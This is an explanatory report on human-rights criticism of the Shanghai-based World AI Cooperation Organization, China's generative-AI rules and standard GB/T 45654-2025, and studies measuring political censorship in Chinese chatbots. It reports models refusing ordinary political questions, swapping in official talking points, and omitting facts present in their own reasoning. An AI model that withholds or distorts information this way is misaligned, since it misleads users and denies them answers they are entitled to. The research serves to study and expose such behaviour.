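# Human-rights criticism of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at its launch

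## WAICO's launch and the report by Human Rights in China

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states founded it by signing a treaty on 16 July 2026. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation on AI and to spread the technology more fairly, especially to developing countries.

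Human-rights advocates were suspicious of the launch. Human Rights in China (HRIC), a small non-governmental organisation in New York, covered it in a monthly report on digital rights, alongside evidence that Chinese AI models avoid politically sensitive subjects. HRIC asked whether China's growing influence in AI could lead other countries to accept political censorship as a normal part of AI safety. Chinese officials, by contrast, describe WAICO as a response to developing countries that want a larger share in AI and a say in its rules.

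### From proposal to treaty

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO in a keynote speech at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai. Akintaro's *China proposes global AI governance body, expresses readiness to share technologies* (2025) quotes him as saying that global AI governance "remains disjointed". The plan covered rules as well as training and technology from the start. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) says its goals include aligning AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards while respecting each country's policy choices. Full alignment seems hard to reconcile with full respect for those choices. Chinese officials also promised that WAICO would complement the United Nations, which they called the "main channel" for AI governance.

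President Xi Jinping raised the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Even so, no other country had formally announced that it would join until the signing, as TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports.

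Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from its president's office, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended. WAICO is outside the UN system, although its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

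Xi announced the new organisation the next day, 17 July, at the opening of the 2026 conference. He called it a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* reports that he also offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Guterres told the same audience that WAICO was a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi had put forward in 2023, and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution. Xi's remark about the Global South and the praise from both guests come from *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which had good reason to select favourable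 remarks.

Dominica signed on 30 July and seven other states signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight brought the total to 37. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, gives the fullest list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It lists Russia under Asia.

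| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
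| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The Decoder notes that no Western country signed. The United States, Japan and every European Union member stayed out, as did much of the Global South, for which Xi claimed to speak. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Saudi Arabia are missing from the August list. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China accounts for a large share of that population.

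WAICO's members include Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Myanmar, which censored political speech long before the organization existed, as well as Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, which hold competitive elections and have lively independent media. If Brazil, Kenya or South Africa began to treat political criticism as an AI safety problem, that would be much stronger evidence of Chinese influence than another restriction in Belarus or Iran.

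Critics first warned about WAICO in July and August 2026, when it had only just been formed and no member had ratified its founding agreement. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and *Beijing Daily* (北京日报, 2026) published the text of the decision. China was the first to approve it of the 38 founding members counted in EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and preparations for full operations were still under way. The earlier warnings were therefore forecasts, based on China's record at home and Chinese officials' stated aims.

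### Governments at the table

Part of the unease concerns the kind of body WAICO is. China has long argued for cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may govern the internet and digital technology within its borders as it sees fit. The 2023 initiative extended this to AI with a principle of respect for national sovereignty, which SESEC reads as part of the groundwork for WAICO. The main rival idea is multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society make rules alongside governments. Much of the internet's technical side works this way. In the Internet Engineering Task Force, for instance, anyone may join the discussion of a new protocol.

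An organisation like HRIC can object in person at a multistakeholder forum, whereas at an intergovernmental one it depends on a government to raise its concerns. Yet the principle of sovereignty, taken literally, leaves Brazil as free to reject China's content rules as China is to keep them.

China's pitch to developing countries also has an appeal unrelated to censorship. A government with little computing power of its own could find the offer attractive without wanting to copy Chinese politics. TNW quotes an unnamed Asian diplomat who told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI skills. At a UN meeting the week before the signing, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a public good that could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

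### Human Rights in China

Overseas Chinese students and scientists founded HRIC in March 1989, about three months before the Chinese army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. HRIC's executive director, Zhou Fengsuo, was a student leader in those protests, and the group's stated mission is to support civil society inside China through international human-rights law, according to Human Rights in China's *About Us*.

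ProPublica's *Human Rights In China Inc*, a digest of US tax filings, puts HRIC's revenue at $865,768 in the year to June 2024, with 97.1% of it from contributions. Revenue was above $2 million in 2012. The digest does not name the donors, but HRIC has in the past received support from private foundations and from the National Endowment for Democracy, an independent American body funded by the US Congress, according to ChinaFile's *Chinese Activists Are in Shock over Cuts to U.S. Human Rights Programs*. Readers may want to keep in mind this funding and HRIC's 37-year quarrel with the Chinese state, though they can check whether a chatbot answered a question without trusting HRIC's donors. The small budget probably matters more, because an organisation that spends about $260,000 a year on salaries cannot run a large testing programme.

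On 5 August 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce barred everyone in China from dealing with Human Rights in China (HRIC) and five other American entities. The ministry accused all six of helping the United States impose sanctions over forced labour in Xinjiang, according to Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026). Nothing in the announcement concerns WAICO or AI, so the timing is probably a coincidence. HRIC called the decision retaliation and "a badge of honor" in *HRIC Sanctioned by Chinese Government*.

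Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, sets out the right at stake in HRIC's July report, though HRIC does not cite a treaty there. The article protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and through any medium. Governments may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals.

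The problem starts with the covenant's exception for national security. Chinese regulators use a category called "content security", which treats forbidden content, including political content, as a security risk. Criticism of the Communist Party is then a security risk by definition, and the test of necessity no longer limits restrictions on it. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Most other WAICO members, including Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, have ratified or acceded to it, so adopting the Chinese practice would conflict with their existing treaty obligations. The covenant binds governments, not companies, so it matters a good deal whether a state ordered a model's refusal or a developer chose it.

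### The July report

Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) is a monthly roundup with two short analytical sections and a long list of news items. The July issue opens with WAICO, the 5,000 training places and China's plans for AI cooperation with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League. HRIC gives the launch date as 17 July, the day of Xi's announcement. It says Xi was attending the conference for the first time since 2018, while DW says he had never attended before. HRIC then describes Chinese technical progress, saying that Moonshot AI's new model, Kimi K3, had narrowed the gap with the leading American systems and that DeepSeek had reportedly begun to design its own chip.

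HRIC then turns to censorship, citing a July 2026 study by two research groups, the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found political requirements in China's technical standards for generative AI. HRIC also reports a small test of its own, in which Kimi K3 changed the subject when asked about Xi, the Communist Party and 4 June 1989 but answered questions about Donald Trump in detail. HRIC had already posted the result on Twitter/X and repeated it on 21 July in its *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026), where it described the testing as "initial", a word that does not appear in the monthly report.

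HRIC also cites a test of ten leading models from several countries by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The models refused political criticism more than twice as often when the request involved a restrictive country. HRIC infers that models can absorb the limits of the information around them even without government control. If so, a model's refusal to criticise Xi does not by itself prove that a Chinese regulator caused it.

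The AI section ends with the question of whether China's global role could normalise a model of governance in which censorship and ideological conformity count as parts of AI safety. A separate section covers information control more broadly, meaning a government's censorship, surveillance and steering of what people can read, say and find. It describes a police technique for reading a phone's activity from its electromagnetic signals, and upgrades that let China's national internet filter recognise particular VPNs, the tools people use to get around it. HRIC presents both as developments inside China and does not connect either to WAICO.

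### The argument in four steps

HRIC does not number its claims, but the argument about AI comes apart into four:

1. Chinese rules put political limits into AI models.
2. The limits show in the models' answers.
3. Chinese models, training programmes and institutions, WAICO among them, carry the limits abroad.
4. Other states come to accept the limits as a part of AI safety.

The first two claims are about China and its products, and their truth does not depend on WAICO. Only the claims about spread and acceptance involve WAICO, so a reader could accept everything HRIC writes about Kimi K3 and still think the new organisation harmless.

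Models and rules can also spread separately. A ministry could copy China's content rules and apply them to American software, or a hospital could run a Chinese model in a country whose law protects political speech. The hospital could easily do this with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. (News reports often call such models "open-source".) Once someone has downloaded the file, the developer cannot recall it. The download does not include filters that the company runs on its own servers, but it does include any behavior trained into the parameters, which remains unless the new user trains it out. It is therefore useful to know where in the system each refusal arises.

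HRIC makes its four claims with very different degrees of confidence. It states as fact that Chinese authorities build political requirements into AI systems, that companies are exporting the models "around the globe", and that the Communist Party seeks to shape the rules of AI worldwide. It is more careful about the effect on other countries, saying that China's political norms "may gain wider influence" and asking whether China's role "could normalize" the Chinese approach. The section's heading is less cautious than its text, referring to "the Global Expansion of Its AI Control Model" as though that had already happened.

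Other critics are less cautious than HRIC. Two months before the launch, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued that China seeks to spread its approach so that the values, institutions and standards of AI governance elsewhere will mirror the Party's authoritarian norms at home. This claim about China's intentions could be true even if few governments go along. HRIC is asking what those governments end up doing, and its July report does not name one that has changed its rules, or its idea of AI safety, under Chinese influence.

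HRIC also never discusses the text of the founding agreement. It treats WAICO as a sign of China's rising influence and does not ask what the organisation may decide, who votes, or whether members must follow the result. A body that can bind its members to technical standards would be a much more direct route for Chinese rules than one that can only offer courses and hold meetings, but HRIC's argument does not distinguish between them.

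## How Chinese rules put political limits into AI models

HRIC's claim that Chinese authorities build political requirements into AI systems is the easiest of its four claims to check, because the main rules are public. A company offering a chatbot to the public in China must comply with a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. A national technical standard explains in detail how to comply, and officials test the chatbot themselves before release.

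### The Interim Measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Interim Measures with six other agencies on 10 July 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy and freedom as well as patriotism. More specifically, it bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause combines these political limits with bans on pornography, terrorism and ethnic hatred.

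Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of new filings, 1,245 services had completed the process by 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps had registered with a local office, a shorter process open to products that only call a model already on file. Those apps must display the model's name and number. The political checks therefore seem to apply mainly to the underlying model, and the apps built on it inherit the result.

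The same notice still cites the Interim Measures as the basis for filing. Regulators have mostly added new rules alongside the Interim Measures, and the ones described here are not especially political. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) describes measures on AI companions that took effect on 15 July 2026, the day before the WAICO signing. Companies may not design a companion to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, and must remind users that they are talking to a machine. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's stricter enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

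China is also revising its general rules for internet services. The CAC published a new draft on 3 July 2026 and took comments until 2 August. Article 3 would put internet services under Communist Party leadership, with core socialist values as their guide. Article 12 would require people who work in the industry to keep to the "correct political direction". The draft also has a new section on AI services, according to a summary by the business news outlet Yicai. It would forbid companies from using algorithms to disrupt public opinion online or evade supervision.

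### Thirty-one risks

The technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 and that CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

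The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the May 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, expected that the standard might become binding in practice. That seems likely, since its stated role in the final text is to support filing, testing and evaluation. AI companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to write it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

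The Chinese word in the title, 安全 (*ānquán*), can mean either safety or security. The drafters chose "security" for their own English title, but CSET mostly translates it as "safety" because, in its view, the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate attacks. HRIC's warning reads differently depending on the translation. Chinese readers see one word, which covers both incitement to subversion and the leaking of personal data. Political censorship is therefore part of AI safety in this document, and HRIC's description is accurate for China.

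Appendix A of the standard lists 31 risks in five groups. For each risk, a company should prepare a minimum number of blocked keywords, test questions, and questions the model should refuse.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Keywords for each | Test questions for each | Questions to refuse for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
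| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |

Only three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting subversion; endangering national security or harming the national image; and inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. All three belong to the "socialist core values" group, which also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violent or pornographic content. The group also includes "false and harmful information" and anything else that Chinese law prohibits, and a censor could interpret either category to cover political speech.

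Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the "bottom line" of the standard, because the keyword list and the refusal test concentrate on the first two groups. The numbers only partly support this. Discrimination gets as many test questions and refusal questions as the political group, and half as many keywords. The overall minimums (10,000 keywords, 2,000 test questions and 500 questions to refuse) are also well above the sum of the separate ones, so a company can fill the difference with political or other material, based on what it thinks officials will look for.

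Defenders of the Chinese approach can point to the other risks on the list, which include discrimination by sex, age or health, defamation, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The list does not name fraud or self-harm, although "violation of business ethics" and endangering someone's "physical or mental health" come close. The main text requires companies to get consent before training on personal information and to let users keep their own chats out of training within four clicks. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) notes that other countries widely recognise risks such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement. The Carnegie Endowment complained in 2023 that people abroad tended either to dismiss China's AI rules as irrelevant or to use them as a political prop.

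The political items are also easy to separate from the ordinary ones, at least in principle. A government could delete three lines of Appendix A and keep most of the testing procedure. It could also keep those lines, because a ban on harming the national image could be useful to nearly any government.

The list omits catastrophic risks. According to Bit Wise, the 2024 draft dropped TC260-003's instruction for developers to pay attention to whether models could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons. China has addressed such dangers in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, list version 3.0 of the framework among September 2026 developments.

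### A question about 4 June 1989

Suppose a user asks a new chatbot what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989. The standard does not mention the date or list forbidden topics, so companies have to work out for themselves that a frank answer about the killing of protesters might count as harming the national image or undermining social stability. The steps below are based on the text of the standard, so a company's actual practice may differ.

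**Training data.** Before collecting text from a source such as a website, the company checks a random sample. It must leave the source out if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content that carries one of the risks in the first four groups. An archive devoted to the 1989 protests would fail this check, but a large foreign news site would probably pass because the crackdown takes up a tiny share of its pages. The company must then filter everything it has collected by methods such as keywords, human checks and classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories). This filtering should catch many of the news site's articles about the crackdown.

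Some bad items would probably get through, because the standard requires only 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items to be clean, which allows up to 160 bad ones. The pass mark is 98% for a larger sample that the company checks by machine. Foreign data must also be "reasonably combined" with Chinese data, though the standard gives no ratio.

**Training.** A model whose training data includes only a few accounts of the crackdown may still be able to describe it. During training, the company must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of their quality. It can do this through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, here labelled for safety by human annotators. The annotators first study the relevant laws and pass an assessment, and at least one reviewer must approve every safety example. An example about 4 June would presumably train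 the model to decline or to give the official account.

The company then asks the model at least 1,000 of its test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test applies to the model's own output before any other processing, so a company is not supposed to pass by putting a filter in front of an uncensored model. This gives it an incentive to train the limits into the model's parameters instead.

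However, the 90% test is weak on politics. Only 150 of its 2,000 questions, or 7.5%, have to cover the three plainly political risks. A model could give a forbidden answer to all 150 and still pass if it did well on the rest.

The refusal test is harder to get around. The company draws at least 300 questions from the set that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Political questions make up at least 12% of a set of the minimum size, so a model that answered them all would normally fail. The company also asks at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. These must include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refused every political question would also fail.

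It is unclear which set a question about 4 June belongs in. The standard's main text reserves refusal for questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and it requires the model to answer everything else. A neutral question about the date does not seem extreme, so the standard, read literally, seems to require an answer within the political limits rather than a refusal. Companies whose models refuse the question are probably being cautious, since a refusal is less likely to get them into trouble than a badly worded answer.

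At the filing stage, the company sends the authorities its annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions. According to Bit Wise, officials also get access to the model before release and run their own tests. This may well be the hardest stage, because an official can ask about 4 June, and a frank answer could do more damage than a mediocre average score. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reports that provincial offices of the CAC often demand more than the standard does. It advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

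Once the chatbot is open to the public, software scans what people type. A question about 4 June may match a keyword and never reach the model. The company should update its keywords at least once a week and its test questions at least once a month, so a newly sensitive subject can enter the filters within days. Users who repeatedly enter forbidden material can lose access to the service. Bit Wise adds that a chat usually closes after a refusal, which makes it harder to try again with different wording.

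How closely companies follow these rules is uncertain. Nearly all run the required tests themselves, although they may hire an outside firm. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among its AI companies. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can use forbidden training data and hide it from regulators. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright are hard to enforce.

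The political limits on answers are probably much firmer than the limits on training data, because an official can check an answer in seconds but would need enormous effort to inspect a training set. Companies would also prefer this approach. In 2024 Alibaba asked for lighter control of training data, with more of the restrictions applied to what models produce.

The state sets the categories, recommends the scores and decides whether a service may open. The developer chooses the keywords, writes most of the questions and trains the model. A model's refusal to discuss 4 June therefore partly reflects the company's guess about what the state wants, though the state is responsible for the system that makes the company guess.

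### The study that HRIC cites

According to HRIC's brief summary of the July 2026 study by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, political requirements are "increasingly" present in the standards the two groups read. Content that departs from Party-approved narratives counts as a content security risk, and companies restrict or remove it before publication. The summary is the only readily available account of the study, and HRIC does not say which standards the groups read or how they read them.

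GB/T 45654-2025 supports most of this. Its filters act on training data and on users' questions, before a chatbot answers. The standard does not use the phrase "Party-approved narratives", but the phrase fairly describes how a ban on harming the national image would work in a country where the Party decides what that image is.

The word "increasingly" is harder to confirm. Bit Wise found that the 2024 draft largely copied TC260-003, and its list already had 31 risks. CSET singles out the added detail on personal information and copyright in the final version. The main political change is that requirements from a committee's technical document are now part of a national standard.

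The study may also have drawn on other standards. In April 2025, China finalised two related standards, one on data annotation and one on training data. An earlier draft of the annotation standard would have required at least 30% of annotations to concern safety, according to Bit Wise. The final versions are hard to assess because, as of December 2025, CSET had not seen a full public text of either. CSET called the delays a step backward in transparency.

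### Apple in China, and Chinese models abroad

Foreign companies also have to meet these rules if they want Chinese customers. HRIC's news items for July include China's approval of Apple Intelligence, the generative AI features on Apple's devices. To get approval, Apple had to build Alibaba's Qwen model into its operating systems and work with the search company Baidu, which already complies with Chinese censorship.

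GB/T 45654-2025 does not itself require Apple to use a Chinese model. TC260-003 did require companies that build on another firm's model to use one on file with the regulator, which some readers took as a ban on foreign models. The drafters removed that clause in 2024, and it is not in the final text. Still, using a model that has already been through the process must be much easier than putting a new one through it.

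AI services that run on the phone itself also have their own rules. Seven completed filing in July and August 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, and three more did so in September and October. The standard requires such a service to check the model's answers against a keyword list, keep logs, and download updates to the list when the phone is online. New forbidden words can therefore reach a phone without any change to the model. If Qwen runs on the iPhone itself, these requirements would apply to it. Either way, Apple has accepted Chinese limits for users in China, which is very different from accepting them elsewhere.

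The rules are much looser about what Chinese companies do abroad. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts anyone who does not offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. GB/T 45654-2025 also covers services to the public, and has no provisions for a company that only publishes a model's parameters. On this wording, a Chinese developer could offer an uncensored chatbot in Brazil, or publish an uncensored open-weight model, without breaking either document. Other Chinese laws might still prevent this. Under the July 2026 draft on internet services, for instance, the state would act against illegal activity that harms China's national security even when it takes place through services outside the country.

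Commercial habit probably matters more than the law here. A developer with a chatbot in China already has a model that can pass the domestic tests, and training another for foreigners costs money. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, an article for War on the Rocks, argue that the political content of the approved training data stays in a model's parameters even after researchers download it and remove its basic filters. If they are right, Chinese political limits can reach users abroad although neither the Interim Measures nor the standard requires anyone to export them. In that case, a foreign buyer could also ask for a version without the limits, and a Chinese company could supply one without breaking either set of rules.

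## What tests of Chinese models show

HRIC bases its claim that Chinese models' answers show political limits mainly on a handful of questions it put to one model, Kimi K3. Larger studies by academics, think tanks and the US government support the claim. They also find that the limits vary widely with the model, the language of the question and the company hosting the model.

### HRIC's test of Kimi K3

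K3 suggested changing the topic when HRIC asked it to evaluate Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, or to explain 4 June 1989, but it gave a detailed evaluation of Donald Trump. HRIC does not give the exact prompts, the language, the interface or the number of runs, and any of these could change the result. An earlier Kimi model, for example, gave far more restricted answers in Chinese than in English, and a model may decline a question on one attempt and answer it on the next. The comparison with Trump is also loose. Asking where Xi was born would have shown whether K3 avoids every question that names him or only requests to judge him.

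HRIC must have tested K3 through a hosted service, where a separate filter can stop a question before it reaches the model. HRIC had published its result by 21 July, but Moonshot AI was not due to release K3's weights (its trained parameters) until 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

A larger test from the same month points the same way. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked K3 and 18 other models to write social media posts based on short claims. Fifty claims were uncontroversial, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Another fifty were critical of China but factually grounded, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The researchers tried four wordings of each request, all in English, and counted how often the model wrote a post that kept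 the claim at full strength. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Posts on uncontroversial claims | Posts on China-critical claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | Zhipu AI (China) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 95% | 77% |
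| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google (US) | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (US) | 70% | 83% |

Moonshot's API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the model, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests. If the blocked requests were typical, blocking them would have lowered K3's score only from 88% to about 64%, so most of the drop came from requests that got past the block. K3 itself probably declined or watered down many of those, although a less visible filter could have had the same effect.

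GLM 5.2 is an exception: its score fell by only 7 points, less than the 14 to 18 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Its developer, Zhipu AI, works under the same Chinese rules as Moonshot and DeepSeek, so the rules evidently do not make every model behave the same way, at least in English.

### Comparisons with American models

The most thorough peer-reviewed comparison is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in most cases 100 times each. They used both Chinese and English, except with Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese. They drew the subjects from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

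In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse at answering questions. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, however, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about K3.

The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This is consistent with regulation having caused the refusals, but a single early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less often.

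The US government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI measures how often a model's answers agree with misleading Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many of these as four American models did. The underlying rates are less dramatic. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

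In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of K3. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and CAISI found very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with those for V3.1 because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions. The Spanish and Arabic results matter for WAICO because its members include Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Algeria, Oman and Sudan. On this evidence, a Venezuelan who asked Kimi K2 Thinking about China in Spanish would have met far less censorship than a user in Beijing who asked in Chinese.

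CAISI is hardly neutral. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented its DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also seems to have stopped publishing censorship results, as Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in a letter to Lutnick in August. Its published capability results for DeepSeek V4 cover five domains, from cyber skills to mathematics, but not censorship. Its assessment of K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute was about cyber capabilities. The US government has therefore published no censorship score for the model that HRIC tested.

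### Four ways of withholding an answer

Refusal is the easiest behaviour to recognise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi to help organise a lawful petition in Canada, and it gave them a practical plan. When they changed the cities to Chinese ones, Kimi refused and suggested official channels instead.

A model that repeats official wording can appear to answer the question. In its experiment *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order. The reply began with Australia but soon described China as consistently upholding peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China."

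In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its English answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. Whether the country was friendly or hostile to China made no difference. Kimi switched 69% of the time when asked about political opposition, so a Kenyan who asks about Kenya's opposition could get a statement about China instead. This is arguably more worrying for other countries than silence about Tiananmen, because it affects questions about their own politics.

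The experiment has some weaknesses. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, used another AI model to score the answers, and did not test any non-Chinese models. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. Still, an ordinary malfunction seems unlikely to explain why Xi's slogans appeared in an answer about Australia.

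Omission is harder to detect, because the answer can look complete. For *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed four Chinese models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 160 photographs on 12 sensitive topics, plus some harmless ones for comparison. They asked for descriptions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. When the images concerned the Tiananmen massacre, the Chinese models consistently avoided words such as "crackdown", "reform" and even "Beijing". GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to use them.

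ASPI's researchers told each model its own name and developer, which they say encouraged more self-aware responses. This may have exaggerated the difference, because a model reminded of its Chinese developer might be more careful than usual. ASPI also accepts that DeepSeek's model was small and may not have recognised what some of the pictures showed.

A model's written reasoning provides better evidence that it has the information it leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, tested DeepSeek-R1 with 646 politically sensitive prompts in Mandarin. According to CEIAS, the study found sensitive facts in the model's reasoning that the model then rewrote or omitted in its final answer.

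False statements are the most troubling behaviour and the hardest to interpret. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. This could be deliberate misdirection, but it also resembles the fabrications any model may produce when it has too little information. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the range of the non-Chinese models, so false statements are a less consistent sign of censorship than refusals.

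A test that counts only refusals will miss much of this, especially in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that four Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. CEIAS found that on its ten worst topics, official messages replaced the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, so the good English score of its successor, GLM 5.2, may be a poor guide to how it behaves in Chinese. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was about 14% in both languages.

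### Filters on the service and behaviour in the weights

A company that hosts a model can add software that scans each question and checks the answer as it appears. The company can also give the model hidden instructions about what to avoid. A downloaded copy has only the trained behaviour, without these additions.

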